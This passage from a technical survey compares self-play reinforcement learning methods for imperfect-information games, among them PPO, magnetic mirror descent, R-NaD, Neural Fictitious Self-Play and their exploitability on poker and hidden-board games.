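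Penalties can also do harm. In Animal Shogi, a small board game with no hidden information, plain self-play steadily improved and ended up harder to exploit than any regularized method. Pulling the strategy towards a reference helps when self-play cycles, but hinders learning when it doesn't.

Maidment and colleagues apply the idea to larger networks. Their method, EMAgnet, runs self-play with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and adds a penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{mag}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{mag}}$ the reference. Apart from a term that does not depend on $\pi$, this penalty is the cross-entropy loss that trains the average-policy network in Neural Fictitious Self-Play, so a single network learns both to win and to imitate its past policies.

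The reference is a copy of the network whose parameters move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current network's parameters after each round of training. Maintaining it takes little compute, but it averages parameters instead of strategies. It does not weight past strategies by reach probability, and their influence gradually fades, so no theorem about the average strategy applies to it.

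The motive for EMAgnet is that a uniform reference pulls the strategy towards every action, including hopeless ones. Maidment and colleagues tested this by adding a forfeit action, which scores worse than any normal result, to three small games. In a harder version, players had to walk to a square on a grid to make each choice and forfeited if they missed it. They compared EMAgnet with two PPO baselines that pull towards uniform play and shrink the penalty over time. The table gives how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, averaged over the two players.

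| Game | Better of the two uniform baselines | EMAgnet, current policy | EMAgnet, reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Kuhn poker with forfeits | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Kuhn poker on a grid | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors on a grid | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.179 |

EMAgnet beat the baselines in every game except plain biased rock-paper-scissors, where the differences were not significant. Although the method was designed to make the last strategy playable, its reference, which is an average, was significantly less exploitable than the current policy in four of the nine games.

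These results depend on heavy tuning. For each method and game, the team tried 700 settings with three runs each and kept the setting with the lowest final exploitability. Every method had the same budget, so the comparison is fair, but in a large game nobody can measure exploitability 2,100 times to choose the settings. EMAgnet's settings also include a small pull towards uniform play, so the moving reference may not be the only reason for its results.

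### Which equilibrium the players reach

In a game with many equilibria, the choice of method affects which one the players find. Leal tested this on small games whose equilibria are all known. In Kuhn poker, player 1 can bluff with the Jack at any rate from 0 to 1/3 in equilibrium, provided the rest of the strategy matches that rate. In the equilibrium that is most random, measured by entropy, player 1 bluffs with the Jack 20% of the time. R-NaD, starting from a uniform reference, found a strategy with a bluffing rate of 18% and 99.7% of the maximum entropy. CFR+ found one with a bluffing rate of 7%.

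The pattern held in matrix games. R-NaD reached the equilibrium with the highest entropy in all 162 random games where both methods converged, while CFR+ ended with lower entropy in 94% of them. In one game, running CFR+ for 200,000 rounds instead of 2,000 moved it slightly further from the highest-entropy equilibrium, even though its exploitability kept falling.

The equilibrium R-NaD reaches depends on its initial reference. When Leal gave it a biased initial reference in Kuhn poker, the bluffing rate ranged from 8% to 18%, and every result was an exact equilibrium. Leal conjectures that R-NaD finds the equilibrium closest to its initial reference in relative entropy. The evidence for this is strong in matrix games with a uniform start. In game trees, the only evidence comes from Kuhn poker, where R-NaD followed the bias only roughly, and Leal did not test neural networks.

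All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game guarantee the same value, so which equilibrium a player uses matters only against opponents who make mistakes. Leal let player 2 fold or call too often in Kuhn poker, and R-NaD's player 1 earned at least as much as CFR+'s at every level of error tested, though never more than 0.02 chips per game extra. In two matrix games, CFR+'s equilibrium did better against 17 of 25 flawed opponents.

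## The 2026 comparison of seven algorithms on five games

Regularized self-play keeps the latest strategy stable by penalizing it for moving away from a reference strategy. Ordinary reinforcement learning programs already include a similar penalty to encourage exploration. Rudolph and colleagues tested whether these programs, with the right settings, can match methods designed for games with hidden information. Their study, posted in February 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares seven algorithms by exact exploitability over 7,000 training runs.

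### Policy gradients and PPO

A policy gradient method trains a network that outputs action probabilities. The program plays a batch of games against itself, estimates the advantage of every action it took, and adjusts the network to make actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy gradient method that also limits how far the strategy can move in one round of training. At the study's default limit of 10%, if an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30, raising that probability beyond 0.33 doesn't improve the training objective further.

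PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, weighted by a coefficient $\alpha$, which rewards the network for randomising. The entropy of a strategy equals a constant minus its relative entropy to uniform play, so the bonus has the same effect as magnetic mirror descent's penalty with a uniform reference. If the advantages $A$ stayed fixed, training would settle on probabilities proportional to $e^{A(a)/\alpha}$, the quantal response formula from the previous section.

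The PPO in this study divides the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. Suppose one of two actions is better by a tenth of a standard deviation. The network then plays it 62% of the time with $\alpha=0.2$, 88% with $\alpha=0.05$ and more than 99.99% with $\alpha=0.01$. Play with the smallest coefficient is therefore almost deterministic even when the actions are nearly equal, and nearly deterministic players tend to keep adapting to each other in cycles.

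The best average results in the study came from coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven widely used reinforcement learning libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01, which suit single-player tasks.

### The hypothesis

Rudolph and colleagues hypothesised that a well-tuned policy gradient method does at least as well as the deep learning descendants of CFR, fictitious play and double oracle in games where two players have opposed interests and hidden information. They started from magnetic mirror descent, which had done well in such games. Its update raises expected payoff, pulls the strategy towards a reference and limits the step size. PPO does all three, yet it appeared in the literature mostly as a weak baseline.

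They suggest that earlier researchers expected PPO to fail and so tuned it carelessly. Many also tuned it by playing programs against each other, which is an unreliable guide in such games. The entropy coefficients that worked well were outside the range most people tried.

### Five games with exact exploitability

Most earlier papers reported exact exploitability only for Leduc poker or games of similar size. Rudolph and colleagues consider this a poor test, because a program succeeds in Leduc by learning precise probabilities at a few information sets it visits repeatedly. In a large game, it has to play well in situations it has never seen.

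The five games have millions of information sets. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns raising a claim about how many of the four dice show a given face until one of them calls "liar". The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's pieces. In Hex, each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another or, in the "abrupt" versions, loses the turn. A win scores 1 and a loss −1.

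| Game | Game states | Information sets | Value for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

OpenSpiel's best-response routine ran out of memory on all five games, on a machine with 256 gigabytes. The team's own software computes a best response in 11 to 47 seconds. It describes each strategy by the player's own reach probabilities, with one number for each sequence of that player's actions. The expected payoff is then linear in each player's numbers, and a best response needs only one backward pass through that player's information sets. This description is about a thousand times smaller than the game tree. The software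 also generates payoffs as it needs them instead of storing them.

### Seven algorithms and 7,000 runs

Three of the algorithms are generic policy gradient methods: PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent. PPG is a relative of PPO that trains its value estimates partly in separate phases, and magnetic mirror descent was PPO with one extra penalty in the loss. The three performed alike, as their similarity would suggest.

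The other four are Neural Fictitious Self-Play, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) and ESCHER. ESCHER, which Stephen McAleer and colleagues published in 2023, is a form of counterfactual regret minimization. It learns the value of each full history and computes regrets from those values, which avoids dividing by small sampling probabilities. Like Neural Fictitious Self-Play, it trains a network to approximate the average policy.

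Every algorithm used a network with three layers of 512 units and trained for 10 million steps. For each algorithm and game, the team drew 50 configurations by scaling the default settings by random powers of two, mostly between 1/8 and 8, and ran each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five configurations with the lowest average exploitability with ten fresh seeds each, which added 1,750 runs. The fresh seeds matter because the best of 50 configurations scored well in the first runs partly by luck.

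Samuel Sokota, who introduced magnetic mirror descent, co-wrote the study, and he and his co-authors ask readers to scrutinise how they tuned the rival methods. The starting points were unequal, since the policy gradient sweep began from an entropy coefficient of 0.05, already inside the best range, while most settings for Neural Fictitious Self-Play came from an example script for Leduc poker. The team did publish every run, though.

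### Results

The policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall. Neural Fictitious Self-Play and R-NaD sometimes matched or came close to them but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game and PSRO in most, although some PSRO runs found an exact equilibrium in Dark Hex. Player 1 has a deterministic winning strategy there, so a single best response can solve the game for that player.

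Matches gave nearly the same order. The table shows what PPO won per game on average, with each side moving first half the time.

| Game | Against Neural Fictitious Self-Play | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

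In Liar's Dice, which has no draws, a margin of 0.09 means winning 54.5% of games.

The best algorithms were still far from equilibrium. When the team checked its magnetic mirror descent against earlier results, trained opponents won about 0.14 per game against it in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. Tabular discounted CFR gets below 0.002 in both games within 512 iterations, although it goes through the whole game on every iteration.

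Rudolph and colleagues write that their results "unambiguously support" the hypothesis, but say they have not established it as true. Four of the five games resemble one another. The study includes only the original versions of Neural Fictitious Self-Play and PSRO, and none of their many later variants. It excludes Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR because it covers only methods that learn from complete games and never return to a decision to try another action. DREAM meets this criterion but was not included.

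The step limit may also favour the policy gradient methods. Preliminary runs suggested that all seven algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. But the team held the entropy coefficient constant, and *NashDreamer* points out that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed uniform reference cannot bring exploitability to zero. Methods that average have no such limit in principle, so longer runs could narrow or reverse the gap.

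### Why Neural Fictitious Self-Play may have trailed

The losing method differs from PPO in at least three ways: it follows fictitious play, learns best responses by Q-learning, and imitates past play with a second network. The comparison therefore does not show whether the average-policy network caused the worse results.

Fictitious play converges slowly in these games even when it is computed exactly. After 512 iterations, the exact tabular version still had an exploitability of 0.10 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 0.19 in Abrupt Dark Hex and 0.29 in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, whereas discounted CFR reached 0.001 or less in all three. (These figures may be sums over both players.) Splitting 10 million steps among 512 best responses would leave fewer than 20,000 steps for each, far too few to learn to play games of this size well.

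The average-policy network also had little training data. With the anticipatory parameter $\eta$ at its default of 0.1, players use their best responses in a tenth of games, so about 1 million of the 10 million steps enter the supervised memories, whereas PPO learns from every step. Abrupt Dark Hex has 27 times as many information sets as there are records in those memories. The reservoirs, which hold 2 million records each by default, never filled, so reservoir sampling had no effect in such runs.

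The sweep weakly suggests that the bottleneck in Neural Fictitious Self-Play is on the best-response side rather than in the average-policy network. The team estimated how much each setting affected exploitability. The most influential was $\eta$ in two games, the Q-learner's learning rate in two, and the size of the Q-learner's memory in one. The average-policy network's learning rate and memory size never ranked in the top two. However, the network could still be a bottleneck even if its settings mattered little within the range tested.

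### An experiment that would separate the causes

These games are small enough to settle the question directly. An experimenter could run fictitious play in four versions, combining exact or learned best responses with an exact or a fitted average:

| | Exact average | Average-policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best responses | tabular fictitious play | measures the cost of imitation |
| Q-learned best responses | measures the cost of slow learning | Neural Fictitious Self-Play |

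This experiment could be run with existing tools. At 47 seconds per iteration, 512 exact best responses would take about seven hours. To get the exact average of learned responses, the experimenter would save the Q-network at regular intervals, convert each copy into the player's own reach probabilities and average them. The average would need no further weighting because these probabilities already include the reach weights. If it were much less exploitable than the average-policy network trained in the same run, the problem would be the network. If the two were about equally exploitable, the problem would be the best responses or fictitious play itself.

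Two more runs should replace Q-learning with PPO, since the hypothesis is partly about the learner. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* uses PPO with a trained average strategy in games with continuous actions. *Bench-MFG* (2026) is closer to this design because it compares PPO, Q-learning and exact best responses inside one fictitious-play loop. However, it studies mean-field games, in which each player responds to the behaviour of a very large crowd, so its results do not carry over directly to two-player games.

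### Nash Policy Gradient

Yu, Liu and colleagues ran something like part of this experiment in *NashPG* (October 2025). They compared their own method with a version of Neural Fictitious Self-Play that has no average-policy network. This version trains each best response with PPO, stores it, and draws opponents uniformly from the stored agents. Of the four methods compared, it still had the highest exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, and it did not converge in Dark Hex.

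The failure probably comes from the slow pace of fictitious play. The run trained only 50 best responses, each from scratch, and exact fictitious play needs far more than that in similar games. Imitation error can't be the cause, because nothing was imitated, and neither can Q-learning.

Their main proposal, Nash Policy Gradient, keeps a moving reference like R-NaD but puts the penalty in PPO's training objective instead of in the rewards. They suspected that R-NaD did badly in the 2025 comparison because its update rule is less mature than PPO's, not because moving the reference is a bad idea. In each of 50 rounds, the program trains with a fixed reference and $\alpha=0.2$, and the result becomes the next reference.

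The theory rests on one inequality. Let $B(z;z')$ be a Bregman divergence, a family of distance measures that includes half the squared distance and relative entropy. If $\rho$ is the reference, $M(\rho)$ the equilibrium of the penalised game and $z^*$ any true equilibrium, then

$$B(z^*;\rho)\;\ge\;B(z^*;M(\rho))+B(M(\rho);\rho).$$

Each round therefore brings the players closer to equilibrium by at least the distance they moved. In matching pennies with squared distance and a penalty of 0.2, the formula from the previous section gives 3.8% of the original squared distance for the first term on the right and 96.2% for the second, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

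The theorem assumes that the players solve every round exactly, and Yu and colleagues claim no guarantee for the neural version. It also requires an equilibrium inside the region where the divergence is smooth. With relative entropy, such an equilibrium must give every complete plan positive probability. Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, because players never fold a King to a bet in equilibrium.

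Nash Policy Gradient reached the lowest exploitability in Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, while magnetic mirror descent levelled off at a higher exploitability, as one would expect with a fixed reference. I would treat the exact margins with caution, because the networks lacked perfect recall (they saw the current board but not the order of past moves) and the team estimated exploitability by training an opponent for only 2,000 steps. In Battleship and no-limit hold'em, the estimates were negative. True exploitability can't be negative, so the trained opponents were too weak. For those games the team used Elo ratings from a tournament, where Nash Policy Gradient finished highest.

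Shrinking the penalty, the usual alternative to moving the reference, did poorly in the comparison. In Kuhn poker with sampled games, exploitability fell at first and then rose again as $\alpha$ approached 0.001.

### Noise in PPO's advantage estimates

In a May 2026 reply, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina accept that policy gradients work but argue that standard PPO handles hidden information badly. PPO usually estimates advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the change in predicted value at each move through the rest of the sampled game. Fan and Farina point out that this sum includes the luck of every later random move, even if the predictions are perfect.

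In matching pennies where player 2 moves second without seeing player 1's choice, Heads and Tails are equally good for player 1 at equilibrium, so both have an advantage of zero. But after player 1 picks Heads, the estimate of its advantage is +1 if player 2 picks Heads and −1 otherwise. With noise of that size, detecting a true advantage of 0.05 at two standard errors takes 1,600 samples. The noise fades in single-player tasks as the strategy becomes deterministic, but it stays in equilibrium play because the players have to keep mixing.

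Fan and Farina replace the value prediction with a network that estimates the value of every action and receives both players' hidden information during training. The program compares each later move with the predicted value of that move, so the luck cancels out. In the example, the estimate is exactly zero. DREAM and VR-DeepDCFR+ use a similar network to reduce noise in regrets, so the remedy also applies beyond policy gradients.

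The paper's program, VRPO, had at least 15% lower exact exploitability than PPO, magnetic mirror descent and PPG on Liar's Dice and the two abrupt board games, for about 5% more computation. The baselines also beat the 2025 results. Some of that improvement may come from longer training. Each run played about 4 million games, and the board games last at least five moves, so a run on them took at least 20 million steps, twice the earlier budget. The comparison includes no averaging methods, so it reports better policy gradient results but doesn't test the hypothesis again.

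### Evidence from smaller and harder games

The small-game results in earlier sections are less favourable to the hypothesis. In Reddi and colleagues' poker runs, PPO did worse alone than inside Neural Fictitious Self-Play, and VR-DeepDCFR+ and its predictive version outpaced two policy gradient methods on most of their test games. Rudolph and colleagues could answer that such games reward numerical precision, but their study did not include these newer CFR methods.

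The five games also involve little or no difficult exploration, because a player can make any strategic choice in a single move, as Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. The grid games from the previous section are harder to explore. In the grid version of biased rock-paper-scissors, Maidment and colleagues found that PPO with a linearly shrinking entropy bonus learned almost nothing for 7 million steps, whereas EMAgnet converged within 2 million.

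*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) trained four methods on a simple one-on-one fighting video game, with more mixed results. A population method that stores past policies and trains most against those it loses to did best in direct matches. When opponents were trained specifically to beat each policy, there was no significant difference between the population method and PPO. These opponents did best against Maidment and colleagues' method, although it had beaten PPO in direct matches. The methods were only lightly tuned, so the ranking is tentative.

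No method reliably learned the game's strongest directional attack, which requires holding a button for 15 consecutive decisions and then releasing it with a direction. Random play does this about 0.001% of the time. McDonald and colleagues suspect that the strong entropy bonus, which helps in the small benchmark games, makes this attack harder to learn because a network that must keep randomising seldom holds the button long enough.
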